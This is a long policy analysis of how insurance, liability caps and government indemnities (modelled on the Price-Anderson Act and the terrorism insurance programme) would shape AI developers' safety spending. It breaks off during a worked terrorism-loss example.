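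The developer in the example would not voluntarily buy the risk-priced indemnity, because its safety spending and expected losses come to $1.69 billion a year without an indemnity, compared with $3.30 billion under full risk pricing. Trout argues in a review that a judgment-proof company has no interest in insuring liabilities it would never have to pay, so the law has to require the cover. If the state negotiated a flat fee, the developer would pay at most about $530 million a year for an indemnity that cost the state $7.5 billion.

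### Negligence and the cost of care

These calculations assume strict liability. If courts instead applied a negligence standard that required $2.30 billion a year in safety spending, a developer worth $100 billion would ignore it, because ignoring it would cost less, at an average of $1.69 billion a year. A developer worth more than about $184 billion would comply.

*On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn, 2002) likewise finds that negligence and strict liability create different incentives when the injurer cannot pay in full. An indemnity that also covered negligent conduct would remove much of the advantage of a negligence rule. Even the richest developer would find it cheaper to ignore the standard of care if it risked only a $59 billion share of the loss and paid no fee.

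MacMinn also notes that the cost of care in Shavell's 1986 analysis is non-monetary, like the effort of paying attention. A company's precautions cost money, which would otherwise go to the victims if a catastrophe bankrupted the company. Some economists have concluded that bankruptcy therefore subsidises care and could even lead to too much of it. According to Trout's review, Shavell considered this less important when accidents are unlikely. The example supports his view, since allowing for the subsidy raises the $100 billion developer's spending only from $693 million to $696 million.

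### Precautions that limit the damage

Some precautions reduce the damage from an accident without changing its probability. A developer might release a model to a few customers at a time, or build a reliable way to shut it down. Suppose such a measure would reduce the damage from $500 billion to $200 billion. Without an indemnity, it is worth nothing to the owners of the judgment-proof developer, which couldn't pay either amount in full.

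With an indemnity and 10% co-insurance, the measure would reduce the developer's bill from $59 billion to $29 billion. At a yearly risk of 1.69%, that saves the developer about $510 million a year on average, so it would pay up to that amount for the measure. The benefit to society is ten times as large, but the developer now has some reason to act. The same indemnity can therefore weaken a developer's efforts to prevent an accident while strengthening its efforts to contain one. An indemnity with only a deductible gives no such incentive to contain an accident, since the developer would owe $10 billion with or without the measure.

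Theorists have also found, according to Trout's review, that requiring companies to hold minimum assets may work better than compulsory insurance when companies mainly control the probability of an accident, and worse when they mainly control its size. Much of the safety work at AI companies probably affects both, so it is hard to say which effect of an indemnity would be larger.

### How much a developer has to lose

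A leading developer may be worth far more than $100 billion. Reuters reported in September 2026, citing Bloomberg News, that OpenAI was seeking new investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Trout's review used a $300 billion valuation from March 2025. If a developer could turn $1.4 trillion into cash, it could pay the whole $500 billion loss, and without an indemnity it would spend the full $2.30 billion on safety. A free indemnity with 10% co-insurance would cut this spending to $0.17 billion. On these assumptions, an indemnity weakens the incentives of the richest companies the most.

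A developer's valuation is an estimate of its future profits, and a disaster could destroy most of it. Trout notes that the assets of AI start-ups are mostly intangible, such as algorithms and brands, or consist of the skills of their staff. Employees can leave quickly because California, where many of them work, does not enforce non-compete agreements. He thinks OpenAI's investors might respond to a large liability by putting in more money, or they might sell in a panic and push the company into bankruptcy.

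Suppose a catastrophe wiped out 90% of a developer's $1.4 trillion valuation. Victims could recover at most $140 billion of the $500 billion they were owed. The owners would lose everything, $1.26 trillion from the collapse and $140 billion in damages. In the model, they would therefore spend $3.33 billion a year on safety, more than they would spend if they faced only full liability for the damage. The indemnity would reduce this only to $3.27 billion, because it would cover part of the damages but not the loss in valuation.

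The more of a company's value would survive a disaster, the more an indemnity weakens its incentive to prevent one. Microsoft and Amazon have large businesses outside AI that might keep most of their value after an AI accident, in which case damages would be a large part of what their owners stood to lose. A company that sells only AI might fail whether or not the state paid its victims. If the indemnity also reassured investors and preserved the company's value, it would weaken the incentive further.

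Trout's review discusses a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric that takes a firm's future profits into account. They find that a firm trying to survive can take more care than is efficient when liability is the main threat to it. When the main threat is ordinary commercial failure, the firm takes even less care than bankruptcy alone would lead it to take, because every dollar spent on safety brings failure closer. An AI start-up losing billions of dollars a year may be in this second situation.

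Trout concludes that judgment-proofness, a company's inability to pay the damages it owes, is not the main problem for frontier AI companies, reversing his 2024 position. He asks whether each company could pay an unexpected $20 billion, roughly the most he thinks private insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, while many start-ups could not. He is less sure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which might be able to raise the money. He considers xAI better protected because of Elon Musk's personal fortune, although shareholders do not normally owe their company's debts.

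The $20 billion test is reasonable for a study of private insurance, but $20 billion is only 4% of the loss in the example. A government indemnity would matter most for losses well above $20 billion, and Trout's conclusion doesn't extend to them. The four companies had market values in the trillions but net assets in the hundreds of billions, so a $500 billion judgment could exceed the net assets of some of them.

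An indemnity's effect also depends on whether the developer's owners already expect a rescue. If the owners of the $100 billion developer think there is a 50% chance that the state will save their investment, their expected loss in a catastrophe is $50 billion, and they spend nothing on safety. An indemnity that reliably made them pay $59 billion would raise spending slightly. It's unclear how often governments rescue companies that caused a disaster. Trout briefly examined the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill and found that such help was quite limited, although the companies did rely on the government's emergency response.

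### Optimism, racing and wasted spending

In the model, the developer knows the risk, cares about it as much as its owners do, and buys precautions that work. Changing these assumptions can matter as much as changing the developer's share of the loss. The following table shows the invented example with three changes, made one at a time.

| Change to the example | With $500 billion at stake | With $100 billion at stake |
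|---|---|---|
| No change | Spends $2.30 billion; risk 0.20% | Spends $0.69 billion; risk 1.00% |
| The developer thinks the risk is a tenth of its true size | Spends nothing; risk 2.00% | Spends nothing; risk 2.00% |
| Each dollar spent on safety costs the developer three, because rivals gain ground | Spends $1.20 billion; risk 0.60% | Spends nothing; risk 2.00% |
| Half of the safety spending has no effect on risk | Spends $3.22 billion; risk 0.40% | Spends nothing; risk 2.00% |

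A developer that underestimates the risk tenfold spends nothing on safety even if it is liable for the full $500 billion loss. Trout's review gives several reasons to expect such errors. People tend to neglect very unlikely disasters, founders of technology start-ups are unusually optimistic, and no AI company has long experience of the technology. There may also be a "winner's curse", in which the company that moves fastest is the one that most underestimates the danger.

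A risk-priced fee can correct a developer's overconfidence because the fee depends on the state's estimate of the risk, not the developer's. In the example, an overconfident developer with 10% co-insurance and a fully risk-priced fee would spend $2.19 billion on safety, close to the best level. Overconfidence is therefore a stronger argument for the fee than bankruptcy alone, but the argument fails if the state is as mistaken as the developer.

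A yearly fee would also help with managers' short time horizons, because it would bring some of the cost of a future catastrophe into this year's accounts. At a yearly risk of 1%, an executive who stays for four years has about a 96% chance of leaving before a catastrophe happens. The sociologist John Downer, whom Trout quotes, argues that short management tenures and quarterly earnings reports make it difficult to hold anyone accountable for preventing very rare accidents.

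Racing between developers is harder to correct with financial incentives. A company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers and investors on top of paying for the tests. If this triples the true cost of safety, a developer facing the full loss spends $1.20 billion on safety instead of $2.30 billion. A fully risk-priced fee would not raise this spending, because it creates the same incentives as full liability. Trout similarly concludes that fair insurance premiums alone would not change the trade-off between safety and speed. He thinks insurers could still enforce a minimum level of safety by refusing to cover companies that fall below it. A state could set similar conditions for an indemnity.

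Trout argues that the industry invests too little in safety, citing a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers said safety research deserved higher priority. The survey records researchers' opinions and can't show how much of the shortfall comes from racing rather than from optimism or limited liability.

The last row of the table shows why spending is a poor measure of safety. When half of the money is wasted, a developer facing the full loss spends more than before and still creates twice the risk. Some of the waste may be deliberate, because a company can reduce its liability by hiding evidence of carelessness as well as by preventing harm. Trout describes cyber insurance cases in which lawyers supplied by the insurer stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. This made the company less likely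 to lose a lawsuit but also less able to prevent the next attack. An indemnity that gave discounts for spending, documents or certificates could reward the same behaviour.

### Evidence from drivers and polluting companies

No AI catastrophe has tested how a developer's share of a loss changes its spending on safety, so the evidence on moral hazard comes from other industries. Some of the most direct evidence comes from car insurance, because American states adopted their rules at different times. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws in Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2003) analysed the 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998, when many states made insurance compulsory or adopted no-fault laws, which reduce drivers' liability for accidents.

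Cohen and Dehejia found that wider auto insurance coverage led to more traffic deaths. States with more insured drivers may differ in other ways, so a simple comparison could mislead. They therefore used instrumental variables, a method that isolates changes in insurance arising from an outside cause, such as a new law. The working paper's abstract reports that the reduction in liability under no-fault laws raised deaths by about 6%, while NBER's summary of the research, *Auto Insurance and Traffic Fatalities*, puts the effect at about 10%. The summary suggests that insured drivers may go slightly faster, wear seat belts less often, keep older cars without air bags or drive more.

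*On the Road Again* looks instead at the amount of cover. Using data on American states from 1982 to 2006, it finds that increases in legally required minimum insurance were associated with higher death rates. Setting that minimum resembles choosing how much of a loss an indemnity should cover, but an association is weaker evidence of cause.

The findings on no-fault laws are disputed. Trout's review reports that extensive research has found no conclusive evidence of more accidents in no-fault states. Even if Cohen and Dehejia are right, the 6% rise they found is far smaller than the effect in the worked example, where the indemnity with 10% co-insurance increases the risk by about 69% compared with bankruptcy. Drivers also have a strong reason to be careful however well they are insured, because they can die in a crash. A company that harms only outsiders has less of this incentive, so an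 indemnity could affect developers more than car insurance affects drivers.

Car insurance also provides evidence that monitoring reduces risk. Trout cites an American study by Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman of drivers who let their insurers monitor them for a possible discount. Safer drivers were more likely to volunteer, and those who did became about 30% safer still. This supports risk-priced fees, though people who volunteer for monitoring may respond to it better than companies that have no choice.

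Research on pollution is closer to an AI developer's situation because it involves companies that harm third parties. Trout's review cites evidence that judgment-proof polluters take less care and that compulsory insurance can improve their conduct. Insurance's effect depends on the type of accident. For frequent, minor pollution, a study by Shiyi Chen and colleagues found that insured firms became less careful, and a study of Chinese firms found at best a weak improvement. For rarer and more serious accidents, such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks, insurance appears to have reduced harm.

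Trout thinks this difference helps explain when insurers are useful. An insurer cannot afford to learn from a single huge loss, so it has to study and inspect the risk beforehand. However, Trout's category of catastrophic accidents starts at $100 million, and the loss in the example is 5,000 times that. The evidence shows that insurers can reduce serious industrial accidents, but not whether they could do the same for accidents too large for them to cover.

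In laboratory experiments, Jantsje Mol and colleagues found that insurance reduced people's care less when a loss was very unlikely than when it was more likely. One explanation is that people ignore very small risks whether or not they have insurance. If developers do the same, an indemnity would reduce their care very little, because they would already be taking little.

### When insurers reduce harm

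Trout's review argues that whether insurance makes an industry safer or more careless depends on how much care companies take before they are insured. If they already take the right amount, insurance can only make things worse. If they take too little, because of racing, optimism or limited assets, insurance can reduce harm overall if the insurer's efforts to control risk outweigh the moral hazard it creates.

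Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, could profit if governments followed his advice. He reports that the company did not fund the research and that he completed it before joining. The review also covers many cases in which insurers failed. It does not estimate the size of the effects, so it is better evidence about when insurers succeed than about how much insurance would improve AI safety.

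How much insurers improve safety seems to depend on several conditions. They take more care with a few large customers than with many small ones, and people in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million receive much more attention. Specialised insurers do better than general ones, and mutual insurers have the best record, partly because their members have a reason to monitor one another. Competition can discourage an insurer from investing in safety research, since rivals may offer lower premiums to the customers it has made safer.

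Clear liability also encourages spending on safety. Trout (2026) gives the example of American workers' compensation laws, which made employers responsible for injuries without proof of fault. Insurers then sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories. Under a negligence rule, they would have had more reason to spend money on lawyers to dispute fault. Injury rates fell by 50% between 1926 and 1945, though insurers did not cause the whole decline, because technology and working practices also changed a great deal over those years.

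A government indemnity would meet some of these conditions, since it would cover a few very large companies for rare disasters. But the state has no shareholders who lose money when it misjudges a risk, and Trout reports that governments struggle to charge prices that reflect risk. He expects the worst moral hazard from national compensation funds such as the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund in the United States, which depends mainly on a fixed tax on each barrel of oil, so careful and careless companies pay the same rate. Trout bases this prediction on theory and common sense and cites no measurements, but it matches the worked example's result for a flat fee. He considers such a fund reasonable only alongside strict regulation.

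## Layered liability: the nuclear model and its AI versions

The Price-Anderson Act, a 1957 U.S. law, divides the cost of a nuclear accident into layers and assigns each layer to a different payer. Several proposals for sharing catastrophic AI losses borrow from it. According to *Senate Report 109-99*, Congress wanted to ensure money would be available for victims, and it feared that the risk of extraordinary liability would make insurance unaffordable and block the development of nuclear power. Supporters of an AI indemnity have much the same aims. But Congress has changed the Act so much since 1957 that people who cite it may mean quite different schemes.

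### From a federal indemnity to a debt owed by the industry

In the mid-1950s insurers offered at most $60 million of cover for a reactor accident, and electric utilities were unwilling to build plants on those terms. The 1957 Act made operators buy all the private cover they could get and added a federal indemnity of $500 million above it. It also capped liability at the combined $560 million, so insurers and the government would cover everything an operator owed, with no deductible or co-insurance.

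Congress meant the indemnity to expire in 1967, when it expected a record of safe operation to have persuaded insurers to cover the risk themselves. They still would not, so Congress extended the Act, and in 1975 it added a retrospective premium, which members of a pool owe only after a loss. If an accident anywhere in the country cost more than the private insurance covered, every operator would have to pay between $2 million and $5 million for each of its reactors. The federal share shrank as more reactors opened, and by the early 1980s the operators' obligation to pay these premiums had replaced it for large reactors.

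The retrospective premium has since risen to about $158 million per reactor. Private cover has grown more slowly. Operators must still buy the maximum that insurers offer, which has risen from $140 million in 1979 to $500 million now. That is about eight times the 1957 amount, but consumer prices have risen more than elevenfold, so insurers offer less in real terms than when the Act passed. Because a compulsory levy on the industry replaced the federal money, nuclear power gives little support to the hope that private insurers would gradually take over an AI indemnity.

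The older designs survive in parts of the nuclear sector, as the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains.

| Who is covered | Private insurance | Other operators | Federal government |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reactors, 1957 | $60 million | Nothing | $500 million above the insurance |
| Large reactors today | $500 million per site | Up to $15.8 billion | Whatever Congress decides after the accident |
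| Reactors under 100 megawatts today | $4.5 million to $74 million | Nothing | The rest, up to a total of $560 million |
| Contractors that run the Department of Energy's nuclear sites | None needed | Nothing | Up to $16.6 billion |

The arrangement in the last row is the most generous to the company, because the government can pay the contractor's entire liability. To keep contractors careful, the law relies on civil penalties for safety violations and criminal penalties for people who knowingly break the rules. A non-profit contractor's civil penalties cannot exceed its management fee under the contract.

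### What each layer pays today

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, gives the current amounts for large reactors in its *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. A single pool of insurance companies, American Nuclear Insurers, sells the $500 million policy for each site. If damage exceeds that, the owners of all 95 participating reactors share the excess equally, up to $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total. If a court finds that the damage may exceed both layers, a 5% surcharge raises the maximum per reactor to $165.9 million and the total from both layers to about $16.3 billion.

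| Damage from one reactor | Insurers pay | All reactor owners pay | Bill for each reactor | Left for Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $5.3 million | $0 |
| $10 billion | $0.5 billion | $9.5 billion | $100 million | $0 |
| $90 billion | $0.5 billion | $15.8 billion | $165.9 million | $73.7 billion |

The owner of the failed reactor pays the same amount per reactor as every other owner. If it owns only that reactor, it bears about 1% of each additional dollar of damage in the second layer and nothing above that layer unless Congress adds a charge. A company with 20 reactors would bear about 21%, so industry consolidation strengthens the incentive to prevent accidents.

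Victims might wait years for the money. Reactor owners owe at most $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. The Congressional Research Service notes that this limit protects the owners but could slow payments to the public. Once payments pass 15% of the available funds, a federal court must also approve a plan for which claims to pay first.

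### Above the top layer

For large reactors, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes Congress as committed under Price-Anderson to determining whether more disaster relief is required. The Act sets out a special procedure for that decision but does not name a source of money. Descriptions of the Act often overstate this commitment by adding a third, federal layer. Trout and colleagues do so, and CSIS writes that the government "stands behind both" of the lower layers.

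What operators owe is not fully settled either. Under the Act's present limits, they owe nothing more once the two layers are exhausted, but Congress could respond to a larger accident by charging reactor companies more. The upper part of the scheme is therefore a liability cap that Congress may revise and a political commitment to victims. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report prepared for the Commission to send to Congress, discusses whether to reinstate the government's indemnity for large reactors.

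An accident like Japan's 2011 Fukushima disaster could leave Congress to decide what to do about more than $42 billion in damage. Three reactors released radiation at Fukushima, and the damage to the public has exceeded $90 billion, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service (CRS). The CRS calculates that the American system would provide up to $47.8 billion for a similar accident, because reactor owners would owe a separate premium for each of the three reactors.

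A "Price-Anderson for AI" could mean a firm promise of public money, as in 1957. It could also mean a cap on what developers owe, with a future legislature left to decide whether to provide further relief and who would pay for it. Under such a cap, victims of a $500 billion accident would have no guarantee of being paid in full.

### Channelling and strict liability

Price-Anderson channels all the liability for an accident to the reactor's operator. If a supplier's faulty valve causes a meltdown, the operator's cover pays. Ordinary property and liability policies in the United States exclude nuclear accidents, because claims go through the Act. Without channelling, one accident could lead to claims against the operator, the valve maker and the engineering firm, which might all have the same insurers. Each insurer would have to hold capital against each of those policies, instead of committing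 a larger sum to a single policy as it can with channelling.

Victims also have less to prove after a severe release of radiation, which the law calls an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", because operators must then waive most of their legal defences, including the defence that the accident was not their fault. The 1966 extension introduced this waiver, although *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes the 1957 Act as imposing strict liability. The waiver does not cover smaller accidents, for which state law can still require proof of negligence.

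The cover extends to accidents caused by theft or sabotage. A similar AI law would make the developer pay when an attacker used its model to build a weapon, even if the developer had taken every reasonable precaution.

### Premiums and the indemnity fee

A nuclear site with one reactor paid about $1.1 million for private insurance in 2025, roughly 0.2% of the $500 million it could draw on. Trout's 2025 review finds that insurers work hard to match each site's premium to its risk. They also seem to have judged the overall danger well. An analysis of their premiums implied that they expected an accident serious enough to damage the reactor core about once in every 400 years of a reactor's operation. A government-commissioned study of the time put it at once in 20,000 years. A 1992 study of the accident record found the insurers' estimate more accurate.

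The government set its price with a simple formula. Trout's 2024 paper on uninsurable risks explains that the fee for the federal indemnity was the plant's maximum power output multiplied by a fixed rate:

**Indemnity fee = rate × maximum power**

The fee was the same for two plants with the same output, even if one was ten times as likely to melt down. Better training or maintenance could not lower it. Trout points out that the fee could influence only a company's choice of maximum output when it designed the plant.

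Operators pay nothing for the second layer until an accident happens. An operator that improves its safety only slightly reduces its chance of owing a retrospective premium, because an accident at any of 94 other reactors could also trigger one. Of the three kinds of cover, only private insurance charges safer operators less each year, and it covers just 3% of the $16.3 billion.

### Three Mile Island and *Duke Power*

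The largest payment under Price-Anderson followed the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. Insurers had money ready by the time the governor recommended that pregnant women and families with young children leave the area. They advanced living expenses to evacuated families and asked them to return any unused money, and several thousand dollars came back. Insurers also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. A class action over economic losses followed, and the last lawsuit ended in 2003. Payments totaled about $71 million, including legal costs, or about half of the $140 million in the first layer.

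This is good evidence that a prearranged fund can pay small claims quickly, but it isn't evidence about catastrophes, because no American accident has ever reached the second layer. For the same reason, nobody knows how readily the owners of 95 reactors would pay for another company's mistake.

The year before that accident, the Supreme Court upheld the Act in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group*. People living near planned reactors argued that the $560 million cap deprived them of adequate compensation and treated nuclear victims worse than victims of other accidents. A lower court agreed and also found that the cap encouraged carelessness. The Supreme Court reversed that decision, holding that an assured fund, with Congress's commitment to take further action if necessary, was a fair substitute for suing a utility that might run out of money.

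The Court gave two reasons for its view on carelessness: the cap did not weaken the government's safety review of each reactor, and the utility would probably suffer the largest losses in an accident. The second reason has since weakened, because operators must now carry at least $1.06 billion of insurance for stabilising and cleaning up their own sites.

Both reasons are harder to apply to AI. American developers do not need a federal licence to train or release a model, so no equivalent safety review would remain in place under a liability cap. A meltdown also destroys the reactor, whereas a model that helps someone build a biological weapon still works afterwards, although its developer might lose customers, investors or permission to operate. A court could still uphold an AI cap as a reasonable economic measure, but it would need other grounds for dismissing the cap's effect on safety.

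### The implied subsidy

Critics call the cap a subsidy because reactor owners don't pay to insure the damage above it. The subsidy's yearly value per reactor is the chance that year of an accident that exceeds the cap, multiplied by the average excess. The economists Heyes and Heyes estimated it in 1998 at $2.3 million for each reactor, or $237 million for the industry. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office put it at $600,000 per reactor, less than 1% of the cost of electricity from a new plant.

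The estimates differ so much because they depend on the likelihood of accidents that have hardly ever happened. A $90 billion accident would exceed the liability cap by about $74 billion. The annual subsidy per reactor is then $740,000 if a reactor's chance of such an accident is one in 100,000 a year, and $7.4 million if it is one in 10,000.

Supporters reply that victims get something in return, since a lawsuit against a bankrupt utility might pay less and take longer. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly cited the Act's system for settling claims promptly and fairly when it recommended only modest changes in 2021. Trout and colleagues add that Price-Anderson has earned the government a modest net revenue. But any insurer can earn net revenue before it has a large claim, so this does not show that the industry has paid the full price of the risk. The argument about prompt payment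 is stronger, but it supports the two funded layers and gives little support to the cap above them.

### Trout's plan for AI developers

Trout's 2024 plan applies much of this structure to AI. The developer alone would bear strict, capped liability, backed by compulsory insurance. It would give up most defences based on its own care or the victim's conduct, but could still argue that a claimant wrongfully caused the harm or failed to limit the damage.

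Trout assigns liability to the developer because it can usually prevent harm at the lowest cost. A company that uses a model has less control over it as the model becomes more autonomous, and often knows little about how the developer built it. Making the developer's liability exclusive would also reduce litigation and allow insurers to commit more money, for the same reason as in nuclear power.

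The weakness of exclusive liability is that victims can sue only one party, even if others contributed to the harm. If a company connected a model to a power grid and switched off the model's safeguards, it would owe the victims nothing. Trout and colleagues explain that exclusive liability usually governs only whom victims can sue, and the party they sue can still seek repayment from others. An AI developer could therefore recover part of the cost from that company by contract, depending on the developer's bargaining power and whether the company could pay. The developer could not use a contract to recover anything from an anonymous attacker.

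The insurance requirement is meant to counter the overconfidence and adverse selection described earlier, as well as pay victims. Trout expects insurers to study how accidents could happen, inspect developers and lobby for stricter rules, as nuclear insurers do. Insurers would probably have to pool their money to offer enough cover, which would remove the competition between them that discourages spending on safety. A regulator could control the pool's premiums to stop it from overcharging, or developers could form a mutual insurer to compete with it.

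Nuclear insurers' engineers inspect reactors and share their recommendations with operators. But reactors also have a powerful public regulator and an industry body that reviews its members, so it is hard to tell how much of reactor safety is due to insurers.

Trout discusses a cap of up to about $200 billion, more than 600 times the largest reported AI policy. A law that required that much private insurance would prevent anyone from training a frontier model. Price-Anderson avoids this problem by requiring the most insurance the market offers, but an AI law that copied this rule today would secure less than 0.2% of Trout's figure. For risks that private insurers cannot cover, Trout proposes a separate government indemnity with a risk-based fee.

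### The layered backstop of 2026

Two publications in 2026 put an industry layer between private insurance and the state. Trout and colleagues suggest that the private sector should bear the first losses from an AI catastrophe and the government should cover losses beyond that. They want the government to commit in advance so that insurers do not suddenly withdraw. The government could also help insurers price the lower layers by giving them summary scores, which no private evaluator could produce, from classified tests of a model's ability to assist with weapons or cyberattacks.

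CSIS would likewise have its proposed federal backstop pay only after industry money runs out. It prefers Price-Anderson to the American terrorism insurance programme as a model because companies keep a larger stake in preventing losses under it. It credits Trout and colleagues with a sketch of an AI version, with a private retention of about $500 million and an industry-funded pool in the low tens of billions of dollars.

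The original report only loosely supports those amounts. In its account of nuclear power, traditional insurers cover a first layer of about $500 million and the industry covers a second of about $13 billion. It gives no amounts for the comparable structure it proposes for AI, and it labels the proportions in its diagram of AI cover as illustrative. It does say that private markets could bear, with some strain, a catastrophe costing up to the low tens of billions. CSIS considers the precise figures less important than the order of the layers, and they are best treated as placeholders.

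Calling the first $500 million a "retention" also implies that developers would pay it from their own funds. If insurers covered it instead, as they do for reactors, developers would pay only a premium. Insurers might not yet be able to cover even this layer, since it is larger than OpenAI's reported policy.

Suppose the developer at fault pays the first $500 million in damages itself, and a pool of six developers then covers the next $20 billion in equal shares. The state pays everything above $20.5 billion.

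| Loss | Developer at fault pays | Other five pay in total | State pays | Share borne by the developer at fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $0.58 billion | $0.42 billion | $0 | 58% |
| $20.5 billion | $3.83 billion | $16.67 billion | $0 | 19% |
| $100 billion | $3.83 billion | $16.67 billion | $79.5 billion | 3.8% |
| $500 billion | $3.83 billion | $16.67 billion | $479.5 billion | 0.8% |

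In a $500 billion catastrophe, the whole industry would bear about 4% of the loss. The developer at fault would pay less than $4 billion. In the earlier model of care, the developer spent nothing on safety until it stood to pay $50 billion. Once losses passed $20.5 billion, the developer at fault would also save nothing by containing further damage. For the industry to bear half of the $500 billion, each of the six would have to owe the pool about $42 billion.

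A healthy market for ordinary AI insurance would not rule out a catastrophe, so the backstop could have a cost even if the optimists about AI insurance turn out to be right. CSIS claims it would cost nothing in that case, because it would never pay out. But by this arithmetic, a 0.1% chance a year of causing a $500 billion loss would make the state's promise worth about $480 million a year per developer, even in years without a claim. CSIS wants data on AI incidents to be collected before the backstop's terms are set, but such data would be of little use in estimating the rare losses that reach the state's layer.

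### From 95 reactors to six developers

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines and compares reactor meltdowns with a takeover by a misaligned AI system. The parallel is reasonable in that both industries could cause losses too large for private insurers, but it is weaker as a reason to copy the nuclear pool, which depends on having many similar members.

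Each additional $1 billion in the second layer costs $10.5 million per reactor when split among 95 reactors, but would cost $167 million per developer if split among six. The developer at fault would therefore bear 17% of each additional dollar in the pool instead of about 1%, which gives it a stronger reason to be careful until the pool runs out. But the pool would be fragile, because if one of the six went bankrupt, it would shrink from $20 billion to $16.7 billion unless the others had agreed in advance to make up the difference. The nuclear pool loses about 1% of its money when a reactor closes.

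Companies in the pool are most likely to go bankrupt when it needs their money. After a catastrophe, customers and investors might abandon several AI companies, and a government might order those companies to stop operating models similar to the one that caused it. Reactor owners face some of the same risk, but many are large utilities with other sources of income. Arceneaux and colleagues used companies' financial statements to study how larger retrospective premiums would affect reactor owners' cash flow. An AI scheme would need a similar test, and perhaps collateral from developers that failed it.

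Equal shares are also harder to justify for AI. Large reactors have broadly similar uses and hazards, yet the law has had trouble defining a single reactor. Six 120-megawatt reactors at one plant count as one and would together owe $165.9 million, but they would owe $995.6 million if counted separately. An AI law would have to choose whether to charge by company, model, revenue or computing power. An equal charge that barely affects Alphabet could ruin a start-up. Charging by computing power alone would repeat the fault of the nuclear indemnity fee, because a careful developer with a large model would pay more than a reckless one with a smaller model.

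Reactors also gave insurers experience faster than AI developers can. About 100 reactors accumulate 400 reactor-years in four years, so insurers could soon check an estimate of one serious accident per 400 reactor-years against the accident record. Six developers would need almost 67 years to accumulate 400 developer-years, and they replace their models so often that data from the early years would be of little use for estimating risk in the later ones.

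Finally, a reactor stays in one place under one licensed operator, but once a developer publishes a model, people can copy it, alter it and run it in another country. A foreign developer would also not belong to an American pool. Under a treaty called the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage, countries help one another pay for nuclear accidents. For an accident in the United States, it would currently provide up to about $57 million, roughly a ninth of the insurance on a single reactor site.

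## Percentage sharing and later repayment: terrorism, space launch and vaccines

CSIS prefers the nuclear model, but in its key judgments it calls for an AI backstop like the one in the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA), a 2002 US law. TRIA works quite differently from the nuclear model. The government pays a percentage of insurers' losses soon after an attack and later collects money from businesses across the country, most of them unconnected to the attack. CSIS makes the comparison because AI failures, like terrorist attacks, can cause correlated losses.

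### How the terrorism programme works

Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, American commercial policies generally covered terrorism at no extra charge. The attacks cost insurers about $59 billion in 2024 dollars, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026), and reinsurers bore about two-thirds of it. Reinsurers then stopped covering terrorism, and insurers followed. By early 2002, regulators in 45 states had approved standard wording that excluded terrorism, much as regulators have recently approved exclusions for AI.

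TRIA gave insurers free reinsurance in exchange for a duty. They must offer businesses terrorism cover on much the same terms as the rest of the policy, though federal law does not limit the price. Businesses can decline it, except in workers' compensation policies, which must include it under state law. After an attack, the law divides the loss in six steps:

1. **Certification.** The Treasury Secretary certifies the event as an act of terrorism, which requires at least $5 million in losses.
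2. **Trigger.** The government pays nothing unless the industry's insured losses from certified attacks reach $200 million in a year.
3. **Deductible.** Each insurer pays its own losses up to 20% of the premiums it earned the year before on the types of policy the law covers.
4. **Co-insurance.** Above its deductible, the insurer pays 20% of its losses and the government pays 80%.
5. **Annual limit.** The programme covers no losses beyond a total of $100 billion a year, and insurers do not have to cover them either.
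6. **Recoupment.** The Treasury adds a surcharge to commercial insurance policies to recover some or all of what it paid.

The size of the surcharge depends on a benchmark, the average over three years of all insurers' deductibles added together. The Washington Examiner's *Renew the terrorism risk insurance program* puts it at $53.3 billion, while Sartain (2025), in *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002*, estimated $53.9 billion. Let R be this benchmark, L the total insured loss, F the government's payments and I the part of the loss that insurers bear themselves. The required levy is then:

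**If L is no greater than R: levy = 1.4 × F**

**If L is greater than R: levy = 1.4 × (R − I), or zero if I exceeds R**

The Treasury may recover more than this after a very large attack, but it doesn't have to. The 140% multiplier has more to do with federal budgeting than with the danger of terrorism. According to *Terrorism Risk Insurance* (Webel 2022), Congress chose 133% in 2007, which let official forecasters score the extension as costing nothing, and later raised it to 140%, which made the law appear to reduce the deficit.

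Congress has also shifted more of the risk to insurers over time. A 2015 law gradually doubled the trigger from $100 million to $200 million and cut the government's share from 85% to 80% (Congressional Research Service, 2026). That trend may have stopped, since amendments to increase insurers' responsibility failed during the latest debate (Hermann, *The TRIA Challenge Revisited*).

The programme expires at the end of 2027. In June 2026 the House of Representatives voted 373–15 to extend it for seven years and to double the certification threshold to $10 million starting in 2029, according to ABA Banking Journal's *House advances ABA-backed bill to reauthorize Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026). The Senate passed a different seven-year extension by unanimous consent on 28 September. Hemenway (2026), in *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*,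 reports that the two chambers still had to agree on one version. There were no reports of enactment by early December.

### A $40 billion attack, step by step

Suppose an attack in 2027 causes $40 billion of insured losses, split equally among ten insurers. Each earned $10 billion in eligible premiums the year before, so each has a $2 billion deductible. The total loss is above the $200 million trigger. Each insurer has $4 billion in claims and pays the first $2 billion plus 20% of the rest, for a total of $2.4 billion. The government pays each insurer the other $1.6 billion.

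Because the $40 billion loss is below the benchmark, the Treasury must then recover 140% of the $16 billion it pays. The table also includes a $90 billion attack involving the same ten insurers.

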